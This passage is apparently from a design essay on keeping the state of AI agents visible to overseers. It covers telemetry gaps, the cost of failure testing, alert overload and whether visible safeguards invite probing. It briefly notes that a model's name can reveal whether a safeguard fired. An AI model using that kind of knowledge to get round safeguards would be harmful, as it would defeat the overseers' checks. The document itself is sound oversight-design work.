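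None of OpenTelemetry's required or recommended fields for calling an agent covers permissions, autonomy level or confidence. A company could add its own fields, but its records would then no longer match those of other companies. OpenTelemetry labels the agent fields as in development, so shared ones could still be added. Even complete telemetry would only supply the data, which someone would still have to display to the overseer.

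### Cost, overload and probing

Keeping the state record should take little work, because the harness already has most of the facts, and in the example above it had only three changes to record in two hours. Testing takes more. If the model and each of five tools can fail, there are 63 possible combinations of failures, but only 6 single failures and 15 pairs. Testing those 21 is a reasonable compromise. The pairs matter because two protective functions on the Sjoborg made each other's effects worse. The tests check the harness and the display, which respond in much the same way each time, so developers don't need to repeat them as often as they would tests of the model.

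Independent checks take more work than the other requirements because they repeat part of the task. They are best kept for results where an error would have serious consequences.

Overload is a more serious objection, because people approve prompts without reading them and stop responding to frequent alarms. If one person supervised 20 agents like the one in the example, and each gave two warnings in two hours, that person would receive 40 warnings, or one every three minutes. If the same register failure affected all 20 agents, a single alert could replace 20 of the warnings, leaving 21. This fits IMO's bridge alert standards, which call for no more than one alert per situation where practicable. IMO's code for autonomous ships also treats an abnormal situation that affects several ships as an alarm, so the single alert for a shared failure would be more urgent than the warnings it replaced.

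That still leaves roughly one warning every six minutes, mostly about model switches. An overseer who doesn't mind the weaker model could turn those warnings into cautions. But people can forget this setting too, so it should expire when the task ends. The constant display can stay short if it shows both values only where they differ. One of the nuclear control-room experiments suggests that showing everything all the time could make supervision worse.

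The third objection is Anthropic's argument that a visible safeguard is easier to probe. Hiding the details only partly prevents probing, because the model's name alone shows whether an attempt has triggered the safeguard. Companies can limit repeated attempts and suspend accounts, but they will probably also have to accept more false positives.

This drawback seems worth accepting when a safeguard changes the work that a user receives. The display can show which model answered and the safeguard's general category without revealing the words that triggered it. If the selected model answers with reduced effectiveness, the display should show that. A safeguard that only flags requests for later review can stay hidden without violating any of the eleven requirements, because the user still gets the selected model at full effectiveness.
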